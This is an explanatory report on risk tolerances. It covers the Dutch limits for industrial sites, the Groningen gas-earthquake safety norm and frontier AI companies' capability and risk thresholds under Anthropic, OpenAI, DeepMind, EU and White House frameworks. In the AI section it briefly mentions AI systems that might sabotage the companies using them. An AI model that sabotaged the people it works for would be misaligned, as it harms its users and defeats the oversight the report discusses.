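The 2004 decree set the individual limit at 1 in a million a year, the figure ministers had chosen in the 1980s as 1% of a young person's risk of death. An authority may not grant a permit or adopt a zoning plan that would put a "vulnerable" building above this limit. Vulnerable buildings include most homes, schools, hospitals and large offices. The main exception allows new building at up to 1 in 100,000 for three years, if the authority has made sure the risk will be within the limit after that.

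For smaller offices, restaurants, swimming pools and playgrounds, the same figure is only a guide value, which an authority must take into account but may exceed. The decree also puts homes in this weaker category if there are no more than two per hectare. This is practical, since moving a plant to protect one farmhouse would be very expensive. But if the individual limit is meant to ensure fairness, it should cover the farmhouse too, because having few neighbours does not reduce the family's risk.

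The outcome then depends on where the line of 1 in a million falls on the map. Estimates for the same site varied so widely that the government prescribed a single model that left analysts little room for interpretation, according to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy. The *Regeling externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatscourant, 2004) contained the rules for calculating individual and societal risk, as well as fixed distances for standard sites such as smaller LPG stations. A company can no longer look for an analyst with a more favourable model. However, the prescribed model can still be inaccurate, and according to the article it leaves less scope to consider a site's particular features.

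Group risk remained a matter for judgement. When granting a permit, an authority had to state how densely populated the surrounding area was and how the site's group risk compared with the orienting value. It could allow a higher group risk if it explained why. A government handbook, InfoMil's *Externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2005), said the decree was meant to guarantee a minimum level of protection to both individuals and groups, but for groups the decree guaranteed only that the authority would give its reasons.

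### How a council could exceed the line

Suppose a council wants to build flats for 1,000 people some distance from the invented plant. Only the plant's largest accident, which happens once in 100,000 years, would reach them, and it would kill one resident in 20. The council first checks the binding limit. Each resident's risk would be 0.00001 × 0.05, or 0.5 in a million a year, so the limit allows the flats.

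The council then looks at group risk. The largest accident would kill 50 residents of the flats, in addition to the 200 people it would kill if the flats were not built.

| | Without the flats | With the flats |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the largest accident | 200 | 250 |
| Frequency per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Frequency allowed by the Dutch line | 0.000000025 | 0.000000016 |
| Times over the line | 400 | 625 |

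The decree defines group risk as the yearly chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die, and the flats don't change the risk at any of these three points. The chance of at least 100 deaths is 0.00001 with or without them, and no accident at the plant kills 1,000. A council that checked only these points could truthfully report that group risk had not increased, so the whole curve is needed to see what the flats change.

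The council also has to ask the fire service for advice, according to a review of the policy, *Beleidsdoorlichting externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Blekemolen, Bos and colleagues, 2013). A circular on the transport of dangerous goods (Staatscourant, 2004) followed the decree closely and told authorities to consider how emergency services would respond to an accident and whether people could reach safety in time. In this example, the fire service might ask for a second road out of the estate and for ventilation that residents can switch off if a gas cloud approaches. The council could add both to the plan, state in writing that the town needs the homes and has no better site for them, and then approve the flats.

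That would be a reasonable argument. The flats would add 0.0005 expected deaths a year, or an average of one every 2,000 years, and many people would think homes for 1,000 people worth that risk. Exceeding the line by a factor of 625 sounds much worse, partly because the line is so steep. But the council would be judging its own reasons for a plan it wanted, and the future residents could not object because they would not have moved in yet.

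Some authorities seem to have needed encouragement to write these justifications. The environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM) published *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen* ("Group risk from chemicals sharply reduced") partly to promote them. In the study, the ministry also urged authorities to work with companies on ways to stay under the line. Councils could be stricter than the law required. In a policy note, Gemeente Oude IJsselstreek (2009), a municipality in the east of the country, pointed out that it was free to set its own ambitions as long as it met the national minimum. The weight given to residents' safety against new housing can therefore vary between municipalities.

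### Meeting the number or proving that no more is practicable

Ale's *Tolerable or Acceptable*, published the year after the decree, compares British and Dutch law. In Britain, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, while in the Netherlands, meeting the legal limit is usually enough. The Dutch ALARA duty makes the difference smaller on paper, but a company that already meets the limit has less reason to discuss further safety measures.

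Van den Doel, a member of parliament for the liberal VVD party, had made a similar complaint in the debate on Enschede, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vuurwerkramp Enschede* (2001). He said that safety rules had become more detailed over twenty years, which let companies claim that everything must be fine because they had followed them all. He wanted the law to set safety goals instead. The owners of SE Fireworks had made much the same argument in their defense, although they had not kept to their permits.

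The Dutch limit is easier to defend to a neighbour who asks whether she is being treated fairly. A Dutch official can show her a map with her house outside the line and tell her the same limit applies to homes in every town. A British official can tell her that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and that the company has done everything reasonable, but she can't easily check the second claim.

The Enschede permit did not require sprinklers. A British operator would have had to justify leaving them out, even if no rule mentioned them. That makes the British duty easier to defend after an accident, and it would have been the better rule for Roombeek, provided an inspector had enforced it. Before an accident, though, most neighbours will find a line on a map more reassuring than a duty whose limits depend on the company's costs.

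### Whether Dutch policy lost sight of the benefits

DEGAS, a group of aviation safety experts, complained in its 2011 advice to the government on airports, *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel*, that Dutch policy treated safety as an absolute goal. It argued that Dutch officials no longer weighed safety against the usefulness of an activity, whereas HSE in Britain did. It estimated that Dutch limits on individual risk near airports were about ten times stricter than English ones, and it advised against any group-risk limit for aviation.

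The Health Council had already made this criticism of the individual limit. It is fair in that case, although the limit's firmness also protects people who live near something profitable. The criticism is less convincing for group risk at industrial sites, because the 2004 decree allows a local council to accept risks above the line for the sake of homes or jobs.

A stronger argument from DEGAS was that nobody can predict with much confidence where an aircraft will crash, so risk may be distributed almost at random at a 1 in a million line several kilometres from a runway. Stopping people from building there might improve the calculated figures without making anyone safer. The group therefore preferred a fairly small safety zone close to the airport. This argument applies less to a chemical plant, where the location of the tanks is known.

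The interior minister raised a broader version of the complaint in 2011, when he asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent adviser, how the government could play a smaller role in preventing and compensating for risks. His request described a "risk-regulation reflex", in which the public and politicians respond to a serious accident by demanding strict measures to rule out that risk in future. *Physical Safety*, the Council's reply by van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues, found little evidence for such a reflex. The 2004 decree is a poor example of one, since its main limit was already 15 years old.

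Van Asselt and colleagues agreed that politicians should consider an activity's opportunities as well as its threats. They also distinguished risk, where people know enough to calculate the danger, from uncertainty, where knowledge is faulty or values conflict. By that definition, the danger at Enschede was largely a matter of uncertainty, because the hazard labels were unreliable. A stricter limit on calculated risk would not have helped, but opening some boxes and testing the fireworks might have.

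### Attention areas since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024 and replaced the 2004 decree. It kept the limit of 1 in a million for homes, but councils no longer have to calculate an FN curve for group risk. Hazardous sites now have "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds, depending on which of these could happen there. People indoors in an attention area may not be safe from such an accident without extra protection. A council that plans homes in one must consider how to protect the residents, and it can apply stricter building rules in areas at risk of fire or explosion.

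The government wanted councils to consider safety early in a plan, while they could still move a school or choose a stronger façade. Attention areas suit this aim. They are also much easier for residents to understand than a frequency of 0.000000016, because they show whether a fire at the plant could reach their homes.

The change brings Dutch policy closer to what *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* calls an effect-based approach. Germany took this approach, judging sites by the effects of selected accidents, whereas the Netherlands considered all possible accidents and their likelihood. The new method therefore loses some information. If the owners of the invented plant made its largest accident ten times rarer, the FN curve at 250 deaths would fall by a factor of ten, but an attention area based on the reach of that accident would stay the same. The area also doesn't show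 whether ten or 1,000 people live inside it.

An attention area is therefore a good basis for deciding how to build the flats but a poor one for deciding whether to build them. A council can still ask for an FN curve to help it decide whether to build, and should do so for a large estate. Neither method works if the authority has been misinformed about what is on the site. A map or risk calculation based on the labels at SE Fireworks would not have shown that a mass explosion was possible.

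## The Groningen gas earthquakes

In the northern province of Groningen, the Dutch government set a risk limit for earthquakes caused by gas extraction, a hazard that nobody had foreseen when extraction began. The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, started extracting gas there in 1963 but did not accept until 1993 that extraction caused earthquakes. In November 2015 the government adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk that an earthquake would kill someone in or near a building. By then hundreds of thousands of people were living in the extraction area, in houses not designed to withstand earthquakes.

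### From falling pressure to unsafe houses

The gas lies in a layer of sandstone about three kilometres down. As NAM removes it, the pressure falls and the sandstone compacts. According to Commissie-Meijdam's *Eerste advies* (2015), this compaction makes the ground sink and builds up stress, which earthquakes release along existing faults. *Rise and reduction of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field, 1991–2018* (Vlek, 2019) dates the field's first light earthquakes to 1991, when NAM had extracted about 45% of the gas. Earthquakes below magnitude 3 are usually harmless, but these could cause damage because they were shallow, the soil was soft and wet, and the same houses shook repeatedly.

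A warning had come in 1986, when a magnitude 2.8 earthquake struck near other gas fields at Assen, south of Groningen. A local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed gas extraction. *Groningers before Gas*, the February 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, records that NAM's spokesman called this a fairy tale. Even after a study established the link in 1993, experts expected only slight damage to buildings, which NAM could easily afford to repair.

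On 16 August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 at Huizinge, the strongest so far, cast doubt on the experts' estimate that none would exceed 3.9. People now had to consider whether houses might collapse. In January 2013 the regulator, State Supervision of Mines (SodM), warned that earthquakes might kill people and advised cutting production as quickly as realistically possible. Production instead reached 53.9 billion cubic metres that year (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Gaswinning*, 2015).

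### Why the estimates were so uncertain

No earthquake in Groningen had killed anyone, so analysts had to calculate the risk in steps. They estimated the number and strength of future earthquakes, how much the ground would shake in each place, whether a given type of house would collapse, and whether the collapse would kill the people inside. The engineering firm Arup (2013) counted about 250,000 buildings in its study area.

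Each step involved guesswork. A draft building guideline assumed 40 earthquakes a year above magnitude 1.5, although the average over the previous ten years was about 20. For stronger earthquakes, analysts used an equation for ground shaking from other parts of Europe and the Middle East. International reviews put the strongest possible gas earthquake at magnitude 4.5, while cautious experts allowed for 5. Several experts told Commissie-Meijdam that even the modellers no longer fully understood their models.

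These choices mattered because the risk rises much faster than the shaking. For the weakest common houses, Commissie-Meijdam's *Omgaan met hazard- en risicoberekeningen in het belang van handelingsperspectief voor Groningen* (2015) equated an expected peak of 0.15 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and 0.3 g with 1 in 10,000. Doubling the shaking in that range therefore multiplies the risk by ten. If the risk rises steadily between those two points, reducing the expected shaking by a quarter cuts the risk by about 60%. The risk for a house at twice the limit would then fall to about three quarters of the limit without any strengthening of the building.

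Revised calculations did produce a reduction of that size. When analysts replaced the assumed 40 earthquakes a year with 21 and updated their locations, the expected peak ground acceleration in the worst area fell from 0.42 g to 0.32 g. Engineers in Italy shook a replica of a 1970s Groningen terraced house at up to 0.32 g, and it was damaged but did not collapse. This was reassuring about one type of house, but a single test cannot show whether such a house would fail once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000.

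### How the committee reached 1 in 100,000

In January 2015 the national government, the province and nine municipalities agreed to seek independent advice. The cabinet appointed a committee of five, chaired by Henry Meijdam. The committee started from the principle that living in Groningen should be as safe as living anywhere else in the Netherlands. It compared the chance of a house collapsing in an earthquake with the chance of one collapsing in a storm or after a dike breach. For its numerical limit, it relied on building standards, including Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake-resistant construction.

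In June 2015 the committee recommended a norm of 1 in 100,000 a year for new buildings and, temporarily, 1 in 10,000 for existing ones. In October it set the norm at 1 in 100,000 for all buildings. Existing buildings with a risk between the two figures could stay in use while owners waited for strengthening. Five years was a customary period for this in construction. The committee said that buildings above 1 in 10,000 had to be strengthened first and that their occupants should have the option to sell and leave.

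Equal protection is a good reason to have a single limit, and regional authorities in Groningen had also asked for equal protection. But it does not determine the number, because the Netherlands had several limits. The committee knew that the limit for homes near a chemical plant was 1 in a million, ten times stricter than its own. Gas extraction resembles a chemical plant in that a company makes money from a danger it imposes on its neighbours. The committee treated an earthquake more like a storm, as a force that a building has to withstand. This made practical sense because engineers were going to strengthen houses one by one, but someone who thought of NAM as an industrial neighbour could reasonably have expected the stricter limit.

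The committee argued that a stricter norm, one that allowed for every uncertainty, would not necessarily benefit residents, because it could force major building work on people whose homes were already safe enough. The committee said these residents might prefer to spend the money on other improvements to their village, or to move away. This argument is more convincing for a homeowner deciding whether to reinforce her own house than for the overall level of danger, which depended on how much gas NAM extracted.

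It also advised against a limit on group risk, partly because no such limit had legal status anywhere. The 2004 decree did, however, require authorities to justify their decisions on group risk near industrial sites. SodM wanted group risk calculated as well. The committee later proposed a broader analysis of places where many people gather, such as a shopping street where falling masonry could hit passers-by.

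The committee consulted mainly experts and officials. In the first half of 2015 it spoke to provincial and municipal politicians and to specialists at NAM. Its three expert meetings that autumn included the regulator, ministries, research institutes, engineering firms and four people from NAM, but no residents' group. It met residents at Bedum on 21 November, after the economic affairs minister, Henk Kamp, had adopted the norm. Kamp had received the advice on 29 October and announced his decision to parliament on 3 November, in a letter published as the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015).

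Kamp's decision made the limit for existing buildings ten times stricter. An earlier steering group had thought 1 in 10,000 reasonable, given how much strengthening it expected buildings to need. The new limit did not depend on the amount of work, which counts in the committee's favour. But the committee had called the choice of a norm political, and the people living with the risk had only five days to respond before the minister made that choice.

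### How the count of unsafe houses changed

The limit stayed at 1 in 100,000, but the number of buildings that appeared to exceed it changed. In 2018 the Mining Council, which advises the government on mining, reviewed the estimates after the cabinet decided to end gas extraction by 2030. The table compares figures from the council's review (Mijnraad, 2018) with those in a later letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2018), a news report (DutchNews.nl, *11,000 Groningen properties need shoring up against quake damage*, 2018) and the parliamentary inquiry.

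| Date | Buildings | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2018 | possibly more than 20,000 | Buildings that might need strengthening | Mijnraad |
| June 2018 | about 1,500 | Buildings over the limit on the new estimates | Mijnraad |
| June 2018 | about 7,200 | The same, with an uncertainty margin | Mijnraad |
| Late 2018 | about 2,100 | The 1,500 after officials checked and corrected the model's results | Tweede Kamer |
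| November 2018 | more than 11,000 | Homes and other properties on the official list, 1,500 needing immediate work | DutchNews.nl |
| Early 2023 | more than 27,000 | The whole strengthening programme | Parliamentary inquiry |

The figures do not all measure the same thing, since a building could be in the programme without exceeding the limit. But the fall from 20,000 to 1,500 reflected a real drop in the estimated danger, due to the planned end of production and new knowledge about the ground and the strength of houses. The uncertainty margin then made the count almost five times larger. A local water board, Waterschap Hunze en Aa's (2018), pointed out that NAM's own estimate for 2019 ranged from 0 to 7,200 buildings.

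The count determined which residents would get help. Officials had been strengthening houses in batches, area by area. Inspectors had visited nearly all the homes in the second and third batches and told some residents that their houses might be unsafe. In spring 2018 the new economic affairs minister, Eric Wiebes, suspended decisions on 1,588 of these homes until the Mining Council had reported. In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer, he argued that it was also undesirable to demolish houses that might turn out to be safe.

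When the Council reported, about 1,000 of the 1,500 buildings that most needed work were not in any batch. Another 2,200 houses were no longer at risk but already had a place in the programme, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). The Council advised the government not to withdraw its promises unilaterally and to let these owners choose between the planned work, smaller-scale work or no work. That was fair to people who had waited for years, but the owners of two identical houses could have different rights because an inspector had reached one house before the model changed.

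The estimates kept changing. NAM (2020) included diagrams showing how many buildings had moved between safety groups since its assessment the year before. A later assessment, which SodM validated, found no homes left with a raised risk. The strengthening programme still continued, because only an inspection could establish whether a particular house was safe.

### Why a common standard was still useful

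Engineers could not inspect every house at once, and without a common standard they might have started with the owners who complained most or the streets that were easiest to rebuild. The limit gave the National Coordinator for Groningen, the official in charge of strengthening, a reason to start with the most dangerous buildings. The Mijnraad defended the limit on these grounds, warning that completing every batch as planned would take builders away from people in greater danger.

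This defence is convincing, but it also shows that the estimates were better for deciding which houses to strengthen first than for deciding which needed no work. A model that predicts twice as many earthquakes as occur overstates the risk to nearly every house, but the most dangerous house still ranks first. The error matters much more for houses near the limit, where it may change whether thousands of families are entitled to strengthening.

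The committee had proposed making NAM bear more of the uncertainty by treating the official October 2015 map of expected shaking as a ceiling. If new earthquakes pushed the expected shaking anywhere above the level on the map, NAM would have to extract less gas there. SodM had found that earthquakes responded to changes in production within three or four months, so a cut could take effect far sooner than a rebuilding programme. Kamp postponed a decision on the ceiling when he adopted the limit.

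### What people objected to

By June 2018 the Onafhankelijke Raadsman (2018), an independent ombudsman, had received about 1,100 complaints about damage claims or strengthening. It heard mostly about the injustice of the damage and frustration with the claims process. Few of the main complaints were about whether 1 in 100,000 was the right limit. One resident told the inquiry that 60 different people had visited her about damage to her house in 2015 alone. The limit did not help her because it covered only the risk of death, so a house could crack after every earthquake and still meet it.

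Delay also made people feel less safe. The inquiry met a family who had never lost sleep over earthquakes until they learned that their house was unsafe, and who then had to go on living in it. For a family in that position, a limit is little more than bad news until work on their house begins, even though it can be useful to officials from the day it takes effect.

Other objections concerned money. The Dutch state earned about €363 billion from the field and took most of the profit, so the government that set the limit had a strong interest in continued production. NAM, which calculated the risk, had the same interest. In 2015 it in effect used the limit, which was meant to protect residents, to argue for producing 33 billion cubic metres a year. It called this level of extraction "responsible" because strengthening at the current pace could bring existing buildings within the limit in five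 years. SodM (2015) had asked NAM to work out which combinations of production and strengthening would meet the limit, and reported that NAM had not done so.

In November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the government's extraction decisions and provisionally capped production at 27 billion cubic metres a year, with an exception for security of supply. In 2017 another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen found that the threat of prosecution did much to persuade Shell and ExxonMobil to change course.

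The inquiry concluded that the state and the oil companies had structurally ignored the interests of the people of Groningen. It found that money had dominated decisions and that the ministry had used security of supply as a "smokescreen", even when there were other, sometimes costly, ways to keep homes supplied. None of its ten main conclusions was that the limit should have been stricter. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ministers, Shell admit failings over Groningen gas fields* (2023), Prime Minister Mark Rutte said that something wonderful had become a nightmare for the people of Groningen.

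Production ended in October 2023, and the field closed permanently the following April. Differences in pressure remain underground, and the inquiry expected earthquakes to continue for decades. When it reported, builders had strengthened just over 8,000 buildings and had almost 12,000 still to do, while officials did not know whether another 7,000 homes were safe. The inquiry did not expect the work to finish before 2028. The government can no longer lower the risk by extracting less gas, so people in houses where the risk exceeds the limit depend entirely on the strengthening work.

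## The risk tolerances set for frontier AI

The Dutch government set a risk limit for Groningen more than fifty years after gas extraction began there. Companies that build frontier AI started writing limits much sooner, mostly voluntarily. Their limits usually describe what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. None of the main policies and commitments gives a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so outsiders have to guess how much risk the companies accept from the models they release.

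### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits how likely a particular harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model's developer adds safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

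This distinction comes from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They found no AI company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with a risky application only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They called this a very vague risk threshold. In 2025, Google dropped the list that contained the promise.

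The chance that a model helps someone make a weapon depends on the model's abilities, how many people want to make one, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, or too lax if far more people want to misuse the model than the company imagined.

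### Why risk thresholds are better in principle and harder in practice

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm that people outside the company would suffer. Using risk thresholds also lets a company compare different dangers and, for example, set the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Capability thresholds chosen separately for each might allow much more risk from one than from the other. A company that fixes its risk limit in advance also cannot decide, after spending heavily on a model, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. But a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to underestimate the risk, and a regulator may have to make its own estimate to detect this.

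To use a risk threshold, a company traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and estimates each one. Suppose it decides that releasing a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It guesses that 50 groups a year would ask the model for help with such an attack and that its filters would stop 90% of them. It also guesses that the model's help would raise each remaining group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is roughly

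50 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year,

which is five times the tolerance. The table shows what happens if the guesses change.

| Groups that try each year | Share the filters stop | Added risk per year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times over |
| 50 | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | exactly at it |
| 5 | 90% | 1 in 20,000 | half of it |
| 50 | none | 1 in 200 | 50 times over |

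The company can also work backwards to a capability threshold. If five groups a year get past the filters, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than 0.0001 ÷ 5, or 1 in 50,000. Any model that seems likely to exceed that limit needs better filters before release.

The company can test its filters, but it has no good way of counting the groups, and in this example the model would pass or fail depending on whether there were five or 50. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about people who might misuse them.

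They therefore recommended a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. Their reason was that tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds should count for more. They thought regulators were ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to set such thresholds, but encouraged companies to start experimenting.

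Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide which dangers it covers and what baseline to measure risk against. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total stayed about the same, but a company that kept the limit of 30 in a million for each danger could have allowed itself more total risk by dividing the dangers into more categories. If an AI company measures the risk of each release against the models already available, ten releases that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 will together add about 1 in 1,000, even though each meets the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues warned that a company might excuse its own recklessness by pointing to what it expected competitors to release.

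Since 2024 companies have adopted capability thresholds much more readily than risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with published policies of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre where they worked, counts Anthropic and 11 others. It adds that these frameworks have been a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If all twelve companies adopted the invented tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and each ran that much risk, their combined risk would be about 1 in 830 a year. British regulators faced the same problem when they gave up their limit on the risk from a whole programme of reactors.

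### What Seoul and Brussels asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording does not identify who decides which risks are intolerable. Koessler and colleagues also quote a clause that lets companies define the thresholds "using model capabilities, estimates of risk", safeguards or other factors, so a company could keep its promise without estimating any risk.

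In the commitments, companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. This was a step towards making the thresholds legitimate, because outsiders can find errors in reasons that a company has to publish. But the companies still chose whom to trust, and they did not promise to consult the people who might be harmed. Governments at the summit separately stated that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", but this wording leaves open when a risk is too great to accept.

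The European Union went further. Its AI Act requires risk management for the most powerful general-purpose models to be "proportionate to the risks", and it counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations among them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must justify those criteria, leave a safety margin and not proceed with a model that fails them. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and the company may add estimates of risk.

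The code gives no probability, and each company proposes its own criteria. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code requires the company to defend them to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, whereas HSE's first document about nuclear risk drew 24 comments. However, the participants discussed how companies should write their criteria, and nobody asked them what chance of a catastrophe they would tolerate. Companies also don't have to publish summaries of their frameworks unless this helps to manage the risks, so the public may never see the reasons they give the AI Office.

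### Anthropic's change of promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It replaced this commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

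Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on all developers together, so if the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful companies would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

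This argument is strongest when a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, since a pause would then barely reduce the total risk. It is weaker when a company is ahead of its competitors, because its own release may create the danger and push them to hurry. Anthropic partly allows for this with commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

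On balance, GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points are fair. An abandoned promise protects nobody, so Anthropic's candour is useful, but the main reason to fix a limit in advance is to bind a company when keeping to it becomes expensive. Anthropic may revise the new policy too. It has published eight revisions since the first version in September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

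The current thresholds often describe specific abilities. A model reaches the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons if it could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These are weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

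The policy is much less specific about harm. For weapons, developers should make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For AI systems that might sabotage the companies using them, the argument is about "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Neither phrase gives a probability. It is unclear whether an increase from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would count as substantial, since the odds double but the added risk is tiny. Koessler and colleagues similarly pointed out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

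Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. In Britain, HSE left that judgement to elected politicians, whereas Anthropic makes it for its own products. The introduction to Anthropic's policy does not mention consulting the public about the thresholds. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, has been able to request an external review of the reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can tell readers whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but they do not decide how much risk the public should bear.

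Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Until that happens, it offers its own policy partly as an example.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is only part of a risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. The framework set "high" and "critical" capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal group advised on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company's leadership decided. Koessler and colleagues had noted that OpenAI called the levels in its first framework "risk thresholds", although it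 defined them by what a model could do.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which, without further precautions, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The 2025 versions allowed general release only after an internal governance body judged the case for a model's safety adequate. They gave no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

Both companies also made some of their precautions depend on competitors. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. They therefore share Anthropic's collective action problem. This is a good argument for having somebody else set a common limit, because a company that will only be as careful as its rivals cannot promise the public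 any particular level of safety.

### Whether the White House accord contains a tolerance

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord runs to two pages and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

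The accord has four layers, none of which specifies a level of risk that would be too high. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a statement that the measures may eventually become law.

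The deadlines agreed in December do not add a risk tolerance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies promised to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. By the end of 2026 they are to announce how they will put the controls in place and hire their auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could still include a tolerance in its January standards, but it has not promised to.

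Without a tolerance, an auditor in the invented example could confirm that the filters stop 90% of dangerous requests, as the company intended, but could not say whether 90% is enough. That depends on how much risk the company may impose. Audits would still be useful, since a company may believe its filters stop 90% when they stop only 60%.

### Proposals for stating the risk

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the research organisation SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) proposed a method close to the one Koessler and colleagues had recommended. A developer first sets a tolerance, preferably as a likelihood and severity of harm, then translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. One indicator in each pair tracks the danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and the other tracks the safeguards, such as how often attackers get past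 the filters. When the danger indicator reaches a set value, the safeguard indicator must meet a set value of its own. Engineers can work with these pairs from day to day, and an outsider can ask how they keep the risk within the tolerance, though the quality of the answer depends on the risk estimate that links the indicators to the tolerance.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), deals more directly with what should count as intolerable. It advises developers and governments to leave a margin of safety, involve a wide range of people in setting thresholds, and accept good thresholds now rather than wait for perfect ones. A margin is sensible when estimates are poor, but its size is a judgement, as HSE's division by ten was.

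Borrowing a figure from another industry would not remove that judgement either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They thought AI might instead need a systematic comparison of costs and benefits, because its benefits may be greater than those of any other industry. Maritime regulators have tried something like this, using company revenue to measure benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the hoped-for benefit, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model produced it.

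### The case against numbers at present

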